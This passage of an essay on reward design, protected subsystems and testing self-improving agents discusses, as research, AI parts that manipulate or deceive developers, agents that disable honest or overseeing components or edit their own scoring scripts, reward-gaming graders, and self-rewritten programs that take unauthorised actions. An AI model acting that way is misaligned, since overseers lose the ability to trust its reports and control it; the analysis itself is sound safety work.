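where $\gamma$, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the critic expects a rating of 6. The planner looks up the boiler's service history, and the critic's estimate rises to 8. The planner can strengthen that choice by 2 at once, before any technician has replied. If training had instead favoured high estimates, the critic would output 10 in every situation. Each step would then score 0 until the rating arrived, so the planner would learn nothing from the critic in the meantime.

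Researchers usually call this method model-free, because no part of it predicts what the agent will observe. Demski points out that the critic still predicts one quantity.

Policy-gradient methods are a harder test, because they can work without a critic. Suppose answers from the manual always earn a 10 and answers from the repair reports always earn an 8. The planner uses the manual with probability $p$, which rises with an adjustable number $\theta$. After each answer with rating $R$, the simplest method changes $\theta$ in proportion to

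$$\begin{cases} R\,(1-p) & \text{after using the manual} \\ -R\,p & \text{after using the reports.} \end{cases}$$

The average change is $10p(1-p) - 8p(1-p) = 2p(1-p)$, which is positive, so the planner gradually shifts to the manual even though no single rating shows which source is better.

At $p = 0.5$, half the changes are $+5$ and half are $-4$, for an average of $+0.5$. The changes are so noisy that the planner would need about 324 ratings at that setting before the average change was two standard errors above zero. A critic that correctly predicts the average rating of 9 removes this noise. If the method replaces $R$ with the rating minus 9, the change is $+0.5$ after either choice, so every rating moves the planner in the right direction.

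In this example, prediction makes learning much faster, but learning is possible without it, which counts against the strong version of Demski's claim. Demski did not at first realise that policy gradients can work without dividing experience into separate episodes, and revised the essay after readers pointed this out. Demski replies in the revised essay that real-world situations may not recur often enough for the errors to cancel before the universe ends. This reply is tentative, because Demski is unsure exactly which assumptions the method needs.

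Evolution is a clearer counterexample, as Demski accepts. A genome that leads to more offspring spreads without anything having to predict that it will. But engineers who evolve programs must choose which ones to copy, so they need a measure of success from elsewhere. An animal cannot use evolution's feedback to learn during its own life, because that feedback consists of which animals die and which reproduce. If learning to act within a lifetime takes two levels, evolution would have had to build both into the animal.

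These tests do not refute the weaker claim that an agent that gets little feedback needs a predictor to make good use of it, and that the predictor helps only if its training favours accuracy. The heating agent, for example, gets only a few dozen complaints a year.

### The songbird's two signals

Demski separates predicting from acting. *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes's 2021 response to Silver and colleagues, argues for giving separate rewards to parts that both act. Byrnes asks the reader to design the brain of a bird that has to learn to sing. The brain already contains a circuit that judges how good a song sounds, and the bird learns from reward.

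A bird learning to sing has to decide whether to practise or look for food, and practice matters most when its song is bad. Suppose song quality $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and an hour of foraging earns a reward of 0.5. If an hour of practice earns $q$, so that better songs earn more, a beginner at 0.2 will forage and never improve. If practice earns $1-q$, the beginner will practise for a reward of 0.8, and an expert at 0.9 will forage because practice earns only 0.1. The $1-q$ reward gets the bird to practise at the right times, but using it to train the singing as well would teach the bird to sing badly.

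Byrnes considers several ways a single reward might avoid the conflict. Rewarding improvement fails when a bird sings badly and improves slowly, because it needs a lot of practice but earns little reward for it. Rewarding the wish to sing well would require the bird to have that abstract thought, and its genes to encode a way of locating the thought in its brain. Making past practice seem more rewarding in memory could have side effects. Byrnes proposes using two signals instead. The part that controls the notes gets more reward for better songs, and the part that decides whether to practise gets more reward for practising when the songs are worse.

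A bird that planned far enough ahead could learn to sing from one reward, because bad practice leads to good songs later. If its song quality started at 0.2 and rose by 0.01 an hour, practice would earn less than foraging for the first 30 hours, and the total reward from practice would not catch up until about hour 60. But a young bird has never experienced such a delayed reward, so it has no basis for expecting one. Byrnes claims that relying on one reward is infeasible, which is weaker than claiming that it is impossible.

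Experiments on zebra finches give good evidence for the first of the two signals. *Dopamine for performance evaluation* (Gadagkar, 2025) reviews recordings from neurons that send dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning, to Area X, a brain region specialised for singing. Researchers played a sound over one syllable half of the time to make it seem like a mistake. The neurons became less active after a distorted syllable and more active after an undistorted one. When a second syllable was distorted only 20% of the time, the response to its undistorted versions was smaller, presumably because the bird expected them. The signal therefore reflects how each syllable compares with the bird's recent performance.

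The signal also affects learning. Activating these neurons whenever a syllable had a certain pitch moved the bird's song towards that pitch, and young birds without these neurons made worse copies of their tutors' songs. *Actor-critic reinforcement learning in the songbird* (Chen and Goldberg, 2020) compares the response to an unexpectedly good note with a thirsty monkey's response to unexpected juice. A Duke University team scored thousands of practice songs and measured dopamine as young birds learned, according to Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025).

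Another experiment recorded dopamine in thirsty male birds that could drink, practise or court a female. Signals about song errors appeared in Area X but not in a neighbouring region, while signals about water appeared in both. During courtship both kinds of signal weakened, and Area X responded instead to calls the female made during the male's song. So different parts of the brain receive different signals, but the separation is incomplete and changes with the bird's priorities. These experiments did not test the other half of Byrnes's proposal, a signal that would make practice more rewarding when the song is worse.

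### Ned and the spider

Byrnes's next example is about perception. He imagines a man named Ned whose whole brain learns by backpropagation. Whenever something very bad happens, backpropagation adjusts every part of Ned's brain to make that outcome less likely in similar situations. While camping in the outback, Ned wakes to a scuttling sound and sees a huge spider running towards him.

The adjustments make Ned less keen to camp there again, as the designer intended. They also make him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and make his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. All three changes make the bad signal less likely, so the training process doesn't favor the intended change over the other two.

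Protecting Ned's visual system from the signal would prevent only the change in how he classifies shapes. Keeping his eyes shut is an action, so a part that learns actions from reward could still learn it. Byrnes returns to this problem in a later essay, *Reward Function Design*. Genes can build a circuit that detects a spider in view, but not one that directly detects a spider a person only has reason to believe is nearby. If only seeing a spider triggers the bad signal, the person can close their eyes and feel better. Byrnes proposes that learned predictors in the brain feed into the reward calculation, so that believing a spider is near also feels bad.

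The heating agent could have the same problem. If its score counts only the complaints it opens, its planner could learn to leave messages unread, even if its message sorter is accurate.

### Planning and speaking

Byrnes also imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human abilities, trying to invent a better solar panel. One part of its network searches for designs, while another chooses what words to use when describing the work to its developers. If a single reward could give the AI exactly the right motivation, it could safely train both parts. But Byrnes expects the motivation to be somewhat wrong, especially early in training. An AI that cared too much about the solar panel might choose its words partly to manipulate the developers. He therefore suggests a separate reward for the speaking part, based only on clear and honest communication, though he has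 no specific plan for building it.

A separate reward would not guarantee honest reports. The speaking part can report only what it knows about the plan, so a planner that controlled this information could still mislead people. Someone also has to measure honesty in order to reward it. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that if the reward depends only on outward behaviour, a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught. If listeners' judgements set the reward, the speaking part could learn to tell lies that listeners don't detect.

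A better test would compare the words with the plan itself. This is difficult when the plan exists only in the activity of a neural network, but the heating agent keeps a log of its searches. Engineers could score its weekly report by whether it matches the log, regardless of how many questions the agent answered correctly.

### The part that computes the reward

The part that computes the reward needs the most protection, because training it to increase the reward defeats its purpose. Suppose the heating agent's reward is $r = \varphi c$, where $c$ is the number of correct answers and $\varphi$ is an adjustable weight. Since $\partial r/\partial \varphi = c$, training $\varphi$ to increase $r$ will keep raising $\varphi$ without making any answer better.

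Byrnes argues that evolution avoided this by keeping the main reward signal away from much of the brain. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, he says the hypothalamus and brainstem, which compute the reward signals, do not learn at all. Early stages of sensory processing seem to learn only by prediction. Some higher visual areas seem to have a separate reward for noticing important things, whether good or bad. The amygdala and other regions that help to compute rewards also seem to have their own training signals.

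He develops this view in *Two subsystems*, an essay from a series on brain-like AI that he revised in January 2026. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the human brain. It produces useless outputs at first and improves through experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits and sends training signals to the Learning Subsystem.

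Each subsystem receives its own sensory input. Visual signals go to the visual cortex, which learns, and also to the superior colliculus, which belongs to the Steering Subsystem. Mice run from a dark shape that expands above them, because it may be a bird of prey. Their genes cannot connect this reaction to the visual cortex, since they cannot specify in advance which neurons there will learn to represent the shape. A detector outside the learning system avoids this problem and gives the Steering Subsystem information that the learner cannot easily distort.

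An essay on Byrnes's theory in Asterisk magazine adds evidence from studies of brain cells. A 2023 study of mice found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate number of distinct cell types, as one would expect if they contain many specialised innate circuits. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of the brain's learning centre, so they do not rely on one reward signal sent everywhere.

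The same essay notes that the steering regions keep some ability to rewire themselves, so Byrnes's "no learning" is too strong. The evidence also doesn't directly test whether reward trains the circuits that compute it. Byrnes rules this out by inference, mainly because such a brain would not produce behaviour that helped the animal survive. This is a good reason to expect those circuits to be protected from training by reward.

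Complete isolation would not work either. Innate circuits have no concept of debt or professional reputation, yet a person can feel ashamed of a mistake made in front of a scientist they admire. Byrnes explains this with Thought Assessors, learned circuits that predict how the Steering Subsystem is about to react. They learn from the accuracy of their predictions and can link new concepts to old reactions. Similarly, the heating agent could use a learned message sorter, trained on accuracy, to recognise complaints and a fixed rule to subtract a point for each one.

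### The case for one reward

Silver and colleagues argue that a single reward can produce many abilities if the environment is complex enough. A squirrel whose only goal is to minimise hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff to protect them from thieves. An agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might eventually have to understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help.

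"Reward Is Enough" uses AlphaZero as its main example. The program learned Go from a reward of $+1$ for a win and $-1$ for a loss, given only at the end of the game. It discovered new openings and learned to balance local battles against the whole board. Earlier researchers had given separate objectives to abilities such as openings and tactics, and found it hard to combine them. A single goal removes this difficulty because every ability has to contribute to the same result.

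Silver and colleagues also give a reason for letting the goal shape perception. Mistaking a crocodile for a log is worse for an animal that is swimming than for one that is walking, and a visual system trained on average accuracy would ignore the difference. This is a disadvantage of strict separation, but fixing it doesn't require training perception on reward. The animal's training could give more weight to dangerous errors while still penalising it for failing to see a crocodile. Ned's training instead makes him less likely to recognise the danger.

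Byrnes replies that "reward is enough" can mean two things. One is that evolution, with reproductive success as the reward, can produce intelligence. This is trivially true, since evolution produced human intelligence. Evolution can also create brains whose parts learn in many different ways. The other meaning is that one reward signal trains the whole brain during an animal's life. Byrnes thinks this is mostly false, because brains also rely on prediction, innate circuits and several training signals.

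He complains that the paper does not clearly separate these meanings. The complaint is partly unfair, because the paper's discussion section suggests that evolution explains the newborn brain, while learning from an internal reward may explain how it develops into an adult one. Silver and colleagues also allow an agent to learn value estimates and models of its environment to get more reward. AlphaZero learns a value estimate that predicts who will win.

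Byrnes says he would accept the reply that a system with such parts still counts as reinforcement learning. The remaining disagreement is about who should create the parts and their training signals. Silver and colleagues expect powerful learners to develop the abilities their environment demands, but they don't guarantee how much experience this would take. Evolution needed an enormous number of animals, but engineers with fewer trials can build in separate signals and use the main goal to compare whole versions of the agent.

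Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* for keeping several objectives explicit instead of treating reward as a single number, partly because they think a single number creates unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. Silver and colleagues hold that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

There are limits to what simple rewards can express, however. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no Markov reward, one that depends only on the current state and action, can express certain tasks. Suppose the heating agent states a pressure and then a temperature. It may use metric (M) or imperial (I) units but must use the same system for both. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards for the two choices. Two of the requirements are that MM beats MI and that II beats IM:

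$$r_1(M) + r_2(M) > r_1(M) + r_2(I), \qquad r_1(I) + r_2(I) > r_1(I) + r_2(M).$$

The first requires $r_2(M) > r_2(I)$ and the second requires the opposite, so no such reward exists. A suitable reward does exist if the agent remembers its first choice and the second reward can depend on it. The example therefore shows that a reward may need more information, but not that the agent needs several rewards.

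### Would an agent keep its protected parts?

An agent that can edit itself could remove the protection around its predictor. Demski worries that a two-level agent may not "tile", that is, preserve its basic design when it builds or becomes a successor. One level tries to maximise utility and the other accuracy, so the agent resembles two agents with different goals. If the utility-maximising level removed the protection, it would destroy the structure that made the agent effective. Demski adds that this is a problem only for an agent that pursues its goal by every available route. A more limited agent could have two levels without contradiction. A separate problem is whether an agent could prove that its successor deserves trust.

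Byrnes replies that an agent can endorse parts that do not share its goal. He would enjoy having access to AlphaZero, and would not want to change it just because its goal is winning at chess rather than world peace. If he could edit his own brain, he would not train his senses to maximise the reward that trains his decisions, because he wants to see the world accurately.

This reply depends on the agent valuing results in the world more than its own score. Suppose the heating agent can replace its critic. It will keep an accurate critic if it judges the change by how many correct answers it expects to give, but it will choose one that always outputs 10 if it judges by the score it expects the new critic to give.

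*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives a reason to expect the better case. Reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led to it, which need not include any thought about reward. An AI rewarded for putting trash in a bin may come to care about trash. It could then refuse to press its own reward button, because pressing the button would make it care about the button instead. But the essay mainly covers policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment, and it notes that some people value reward for its own sake. Its argument also doesn't cover Ned's case, because his visual system changed without his wanting any reward.

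The protected part must also be limited in what it can do. Byrnes would want AlphaZero to share his goals if it were an arbitrarily powerful agent, but not while it only plays chess. The heating agent can safely use a retriever that learns only to find the newest page. If the retriever could also edit the manuals, it might learn to make ranking easier by deleting the difficult pages.

Agents have less reason to endorse parts that restrain them. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes observes that many people avoid addictive drugs even though their innate reward system would favour taking them. Some people with an addiction take medicines such as naltrexone, which in effect edits their reward system to match their values. This is sensible for the person, but if an AI made a similar edit, a developer who relied on its reward system to control it would lose that control. The solar-panel AI might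 similarly disable an honest speaking part if honest reports might lead its developers to stop the project. Byrnes's reply therefore works well for parts that supply information but less well for parts that oversee the agent.

Parts can also conflict without any self-editing. Byrnes describes turning back from a narrow footbridge that he knew was safe, because his brainstem reacted to the drop. Both his knowledge and this reaction influenced whether he walked on. The songbird's two signals are opposed but cause no such conflict, because one shapes the notes and the other affects when the bird practises. When two parts influence the same decision, the designer needs a rule for which one prevails. Even parts that make separate decisions can interfere with each other, because one may control what information another receives. A planner could get bad drafts approved by passing its checker only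 the pages that support them.

Byrnes accepts that parts may try to trick or hack each other. Early in training, an AI's planner is too limited to undermine the other parts. Later, if training goes well, it understands why those parts are there and wants to keep them. He calls the period in between the Fraught Valley, when the planner can undermine the other parts but does not yet endorse them. Developers can shorten this period by making the protected parts harder to corrupt and by giving the AI good motivations earlier. Byrnes thinks this may be possible, but expects it to be very messy.

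How soon an agent enters the valley depends on its access as well as its intelligence. The heating agent could enter the valley as soon as it can edit the script that computes its score, even if its other abilities are modest. Removing that permission would delay the problem until the agent could find another way to change the script.

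## How can an agent tell that a repair has helped?

An agent can misread its score even if it never edits the script that computes it. Suppose the heating agent answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, rewrites its ranking rule, and then answers 75 of another 100 correctly. The new rule may be better, or the second set of questions may have been easier. The agent may also have been lucky, since a language model can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

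### Luck in a single comparison

A standard formula gives the number of trials each version needs. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, use a general form of it to compare methods of self-improvement. For success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ it becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

A test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none needs about 1,250 trials per version to distinguish a 70% success rate from a 75% one. With only 100 trials each, the better version would score lower about one time in five.

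Testing both versions on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because only those on which the versions differ help show which is better. If the new rule corrects 8% of all answers and makes 3% wrong that were previously right, about 340 shared questions are enough to detect the improvement.

The problem grows when an agent tries many changes and keeps the best. If 20 versions all have a true success rate of 70% and each attempts 100 tasks, the highest score will average about 78%. On new tasks, the version with that score would average about 70%.

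Many self-improving agents keep any change that raises their score on a small, fixed set of tasks. A change with no real effect will raise the score nearly half the time. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models whose prompts another model kept editing. When no real improvement was available, the agents adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of those did not help on fresh problems. The weakest agent lost 4.9 percentage points.

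ZayxShawn's alternative works like a bet. The old and new versions attempt the same problems, and only problems that exactly one version solves count. The stake starts at 1, grows by half each time only the new version succeeds, and halves each time only the old one does. The agent adopts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins if there is one early loss. If the new version is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in twenty, however often the agent checks the stake.

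That limit applies to each change separately, so an agent that tests 100 useless changes may still adopt up to five on average. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a method that divides one allowance for error among all the comparisons in a run, so each change needs stronger evidence. But a stricter test can also reject real improvements. As *SGM* (2025) notes, a rule that rejected every proposal would never adopt a bad one, so a good rule must also let useful changes through.

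Larger systems have the same difficulty. Zeng and colleagues examined 16 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The scores the agents recorded during the runs rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers tested the same versions eight times per task, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. In a separate test, when the choice between two candidates was based on one trial of each, the better one was chosen 49.7% of the time, no better than chance.

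Some of the 100 stored sets of instructions were better than others. The best beat the average by 8.3 points, but luck could explain much of that lead. A comparison with a simulated pool of equally good candidates provides stronger evidence. Picking the best real candidate for each task gave a result 3.3 to 3.4 points higher than doing the same in the simulation.

A very large gain is rarely due to luck, but it may be due to a flaw in the test. Zeng and colleagues traced many of the largest reported gains to a single instruction, often one telling the agent to use the answer format that a grader happened to accept. Adding only that instruction to the original agent reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. After the researchers repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

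### Tasks the agent did not practise on

A change can bring a real improvement on practice tasks and still fail on others. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested instructions that agents had rewritten after each round of practice. They used held-out tasks, which are of the same kind as the practice tasks but play no part in writing or choosing the instructions. Of 21 sets of instructions that had improved practice scores, five kept the whole gain on these tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none.

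Two edits from one run both raised the practice score but had opposite effects on the held-out score. One added general checks, raising the practice score by 2.5 points and the held-out score by 10. The other told the agent to always create a summary file, instead of creating one when a task required it. This raised the practice score by 5 points and lowered the held-out score by 5. A language model that read the two edits predicted that both would do harm. When a model read finished sets of instructions, it ranked them much as the tests did, but running a single edit was the only reliable way to judge it.

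An agent can test its own repairs. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits itself at night. After one edit, its practice score rose by less than two standard errors. The agent requested a test on reserved tasks and withdrew the edit when the test did not confirm the gain.

Held-out tasks also need to resemble the agent's real work. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) reports an agent whose score on clean spreadsheet tasks rose from 79.6% to 90.0% with practice. On two noisy versions of the tasks, the practiced agent scored 6.3 and 3.8 points lower than the original agent. These differences are uncertain, because the original agent scored higher with noise than without it, which suggests that chance moved the scores by several points.

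An average can also hide losses. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agents after self-improvement and found that every one could solve some new tasks but failed others it used to solve. One agent's reliability rose by 5.2 points even though it lost ten tasks. *SAGE* (2026) addresses this by comparing versions task by task and penalising losses more heavily than it rewards gains. Piao and colleagues use a simple version of this, keeping an edit only if it fixes more than twice as many tasks as it breaks.

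### The success-story algorithm

A working agent may have no separate test tasks, only the rewards it collects. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) shows how the agent can use those rewards to decide which changes to keep. The agent maintains a stack, a list in which items are added and removed only at the top. Before changing any part of itself, it saves the old version of that part on the stack. It also saves checkpoints, each recording a time $t$ and the total reward $R(t)$ up to then.

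At each evaluation, the agent does the following:

1. If the stack holds no checkpoint, it adds one for the present moment and carries on.
2. Otherwise, it finds the latest checkpoint $t'$ and the one before it, $t''$. If there is no earlier checkpoint, $t''$ is 0, the start of the agent's life.
3. It compares the reward per unit of time since each:

$$\frac{R(t)-R(t')}{t-t'} > \frac{R(t)-R(t'')}{t-t''}.$$

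4. If the inequality holds, it keeps its changes, adds a new checkpoint and carries on. If not, it undoes everything it has changed since $t'$, removes that checkpoint and returns to step 1.

Suppose the heating agent earns one point per correct answer and evaluates itself every ten hours.

| Hours | Change at the start of the period | Points earned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | None | 40 | 40 |
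| 10–20 | New ranking rule | 60 | 100 |
| 20–30 | Shorter searches | 50 | 150 |

At hour 10 the agent adds its first checkpoint and changes the ranking rule. At hour 20 it has earned 6 points an hour since the checkpoint, compared with 5 an hour over its whole life, so it keeps the new rule, adds a second checkpoint and shortens its searches. At hour 30 it has earned 5 points an hour since hour 20, which is less than the 5.5 it has earned since hour 10, so it restores the longer searches. It then tests the ranking rule again and keeps it, because the rate since hour 10 is still higher than the lifetime rate of 5.

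If the shorter searches had earned only 10 points, the agent would have restored the longer ones, because 1 point an hour is less than 3.5. But it would also have discarded the ranking rule, which had worked well, because 3.5 is less than the lifetime rate of 3.67. *The Credit Assignment Problem* compares this to a person who responds to a rough period by forgetting everything learned since some time before it began.

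Judging an early change by everything that follows also means it can get credit for later improvements it makes possible, even if it brings no reward at first. Time spent learning and testing counts too, so a change must bring enough reward to make up for the time it took. The agent can also learn when to evaluate itself. According to *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011), it learns to extend an evaluation until the reward statistics are reliable.

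Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering tried the success-story algorithm on a program that searched for routes to increasingly distant goals in a maze. After each success, the program made the instructions it had used more likely in later searches. When the program carried this learning from one set of goals to the next, the algorithm cut the total search from 1.82 million steps to 0.87 million. At the end, 63 changes remained in force, compared with 996 without the algorithm. Many of the extra changes had fitted the search too closely to earlier goals.

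### When reward falls whatever the agent does

The algorithm compares different periods, so it attributes any difference between them to the agent's changes. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski gives a counterexample in which the elapsed time is subtracted from the reward in an ordinary environment. The reward then falls steadily whatever the agent does, and the agent cannot learn.

Suppose the heating agent earns 10 points an hour, minus one point for every hour since it started. It averages 5 points an hour over the first ten hours. It then makes a change worth 2 extra points an hour. Over the next ten hours it averages $12 - 15 = -3$, which is worse than its lifetime average of 1, so it undoes a good change. In general, a change that adds $g$ points an hour after the first checkpoint survives an evaluation at time $t$ only if

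$$g > \frac{t}{2}.$$

When reward is falling steadily, any change that adds a fixed gain eventually fails this test, and when reward is rising steadily, the algorithm keeps useless changes. Real work has such trends. Technicians ask fewer questions about boilers in spring and more in autumn, so the heating agent would tend to undo good changes in spring and keep useless ones in autumn.

A model of the environment lets the agent estimate what it would have earned without the change. If it has learned that reward falls by one point every hour, it can predict an average of $-5$ for the second ten hours. It actually averaged $-3$, so it can attribute a gain of 2 points an hour to the change. Demski argues that AIXI would have no trouble doing this because it learns models of its environment. But the estimate depends on the model's accuracy, and an agent that has just repaired itself may have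 a faulty model.

An agent that can run two versions at once does not need such a prediction. It can assign incoming questions at random to the old and new retrievers, so that the season affects both equally. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) takes a related approach, measuring the current version again and requiring a larger margin of improvement if its score has drifted.

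### Repeated runs and shuffled tasks

One run of a learning process is a weak predictor of the next, because an early accident can affect everything the agent learns afterwards. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods in which an agent writes down lessons after each task and uses them later. Agent Workflow Memory records procedures that succeeded, while ReasoningBank draws more general lessons from both successes and failures. The researchers ran each method three times on three sets of web-browsing tasks with GPT-5-mini. They also shuffled the tasks in two of the sets in two different ways.

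Adding memory increased the spread between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On tasks involving the programming site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with memory from ReasoningBank. The increase was less consistent for two other models, although their results also varied widely between runs.

Task order had a larger effect. The table gives average success rates on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks.

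| Task order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| First shuffle | 54.8% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| Second shuffle | 54.8% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

The default order starts with easier tasks, which gives the agent an unintended curriculum. Even in that order, ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points could be chance, and it remained statistically uncertain after three more runs. In the shuffled orders, ReasoningBank lost an average of 4.5 points. But on VisualWebArena, which adds tasks involving images, it scored slightly above the agent without memory in all three orders.

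Ye and colleagues then read samples of the stored lessons and found that many came from feedback that left out important information. The component that wrote the lessons had no information that the agent could only use a browser, so it kept recommending direct requests to a website's API. In another task, a user who ground their teeth asked to see something that might help. The grader expected the agent to show a mouth guard on a shopping site, but the agent gave medical advice and failed. It then stored a lesson to collect more details about the patient next time.

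The agent could also learn the wrong lesson from a success. When a map site failed to load a route, the agent estimated the driving time from the straight-line distance. It correctly answered that the trip would take less than an hour, received full reward, and saved the method to memory. The earlier the method was saved, the more often the agent used it. In another case, a faulty grader rejected the correct answer "$0.00" because the expected answer was "0", and the agent concluded that it should have searched other accounts.

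The researchers gave the component that writes lessons the grading criteria, reports of failed clicks and clearer instructions. ReasoningBank's scores in the two shuffled orders rose by 2.9 and 1.1 points. Both stayed below the score without memory, so missing information explains only part of the damage.

### Safety failures that old scores preserved

The score in these experiments at least measured the behaviour that went wrong, but a score can miss a failure entirely if the rules change after the test. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that must have permission before each protected action. Language models repeatedly rewrote the programs to use fewer resources without breaking the permission rules. In one task, a full permission check used 12 units, while reading a permission's version number used 1. A program could therefore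 use fewer units by remembering that it had permission and repeating the full check only when the version number changed.

This was safe under the original rules, and the programs passed every test. After four rounds of editing, the researchers added rules that let a permission disappear without changing the version number. For example, a permission could now depend on another further up a chain. Of 24 programs rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 then took unauthorised actions. The original programs still worked correctly because they made the full check every time.

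The researchers next continued the search in 48 histories, each with an archive of earlier programs. When the system chose from the archive by recorded scores, it kept running an unsafe program in 22 histories, even though the archive contained a correct one. The unsafe programs took few resources to run, and their scores came from tests that predated the new rules.

Retesting the archived programs solved most of the problem. With updated scores, the system ended all 48 histories with a program that was correct on the main tests. On new combinations of events, three programs were still unsafe, compared with 25 when the system relied on old scores. In a related experiment, retesting only the programs chosen for further editing did not help, because the unsafe ones kept running.

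Failures could persist even when the rules stayed the same and the tests detected them. Many systems keep the current program if every proposed replacement fails. In 14 cases where the current program had also failed, this policy left it running, while returning to the original program restored safety every time.

Which program the language model edited next also mattered. Zhang and colleagues started from 42 failed programs and gave the models six rounds to repair them. Editing the failed program left 14 unsafe after those rounds, whereas editing the original left one. Stronger models left few unsafe programs from either starting point, but an unsafe program could still act while they were repairing it.

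The safest arrangements still benefited from self-improvement. One tested every program in full from the start. Another returned to an earlier program that passed the current tests, or paused if there was none. Both ended with correct programs that cost over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of testing. These were controlled tasks with reliable tests, so the saving may not carry over to other systems.

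An earlier version can be unsafe even if it passed the tests in use at the time. From each of 72 histories, the researchers took the last program that had passed the old tests. Of these programs, 20 were unsafe under the new rules and 15 made other mistakes. The originals remained correct only because their full check happened to cover the new rules.

### Testing the retriever's repair

The heating agent's original retriever has no such advantage, since it cannot read the dates in the reissued manuals. But knowing the fault makes the repair easier to test. Suppose reissued manuals account for 5% of questions, and the repair raises success on those from 10% to 90%. The agent's overall score might rise from 70% to 74%, a difference that takes about 2,000 questions per version to detect. If the test uses only the affected questions, ten per version would nearly always reveal the improvement.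 Some of these questions should come from manuals the agent did not see while writing the repair, in case the new rule works only on the manuals it did see.

Ruling out damage elsewhere takes more questions. If the agent still correctly answers all 300 questions that it got right with the old retriever, the new one probably spoils fewer than 1% of such answers. Engineers should ask each question several times, because one correct answer may be luck. If the agent will go on learning, they should also repeat the learning process from the same starting point, with the questions in a different order each time.

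Other tests should cover behaviour that the score ignores, such as whether the retriever opens documents the technician isn't allowed to see. These tests need repeating when the rules change, even if the retriever stays the same.

The agent should keep the old retriever so that it can undo the repair, but restoring it would bring back the outdated pages. If the repair fails, the agent could use the old retriever for unchanged manuals and pass questions about reissued ones to a person. Undoing a repair cannot reverse its effects outside the agent. For example, a technician may already have set a boiler to the wrong pressure. Where a wrong answer could do serious harm, the tests should therefore come before the new retriever answers real questions.

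## What happens when the improvement process can itself be changed?

To improve itself, the heating agent needs procedures for choosing what to work on, turning complaints into edits, and testing changes such as the new retriever. In most current systems, people write these procedures and the agent can't change them. An agent that could change them might get better at improving itself, but it might also weaken the tests that its changes have to pass.

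### Intrinsic metacognitive learning

Liu and van der Schaar argued in 2025 that lasting self-improvement requires intrinsic metacognitive learning, in which an agent assesses, plans and evaluates its own learning. They divide this ability into three components. Metacognitive knowledge is the agent's understanding of what it can do, what a task demands and which ways of learning are available. Metacognitive planning is choosing what to learn next and how. Metacognitive evaluation is tracking progress and using it to judge how well the agent's way of learning works.

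Suppose the heating agent knows that it often misreads pressure tables. It plans to practise on fifty old tables and store the worked examples in its memory. If its error rate barely falls, it concludes that stored examples don't help and writes a script to read the tables instead.

Liu and van der Schaar call the metacognition extrinsic when a person or a fixed program makes these choices. People write the first version of every agent, so the distinction depends on who makes the choices while the agent is learning.

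They give two reasons why fixed procedures fall short. First, agents meet new kinds of task. A procedure that trains a model on its own correct solutions may work for reasoning problems but not for fine motor skills. Second, procedures stop working as agents improve. Work from 2024 found that self-improvement loops lost their effect when models became better at producing answers than at checking them. Similarly, complaints may be enough to guide the heating agent while its mistakes are obvious, but not once the remaining mistakes are too subtle for technicians to notice.

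Liu and van der Schaar's evidence comes from case studies. STaR trains a language model on its own successful reasoning, but people set the order of the tasks, the training method and the measure of success. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, chooses its next task based on what it can already do. It did better than versions with outside guidance, including a curriculum designed by experts. But Voyager always acquires skills the same way, and Liu and van der Schaar find that few agents, if any, revise how they learn. They call these observations preliminary. The systems also differ in much more than who controls the learning.

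### Reasons to keep some loops fixed

Liu and van der Schaar do not want agents to control everything, because an agent that set all its own goals could get stuck in unproductive learning or drift away from what people want. They suggest that people could set the goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them, or hand over control gradually as the agent earns trust. They would confine learning by trial and error to closed test environments until there is robust monitoring.

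Fixed standards also let people compare versions of an agent. If the heating agent rewrites its grading script and its score rises from 70% to 80%, the increase could reflect better answers or more lenient grading. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore calls for standards that people can test independently of the rule being revised.

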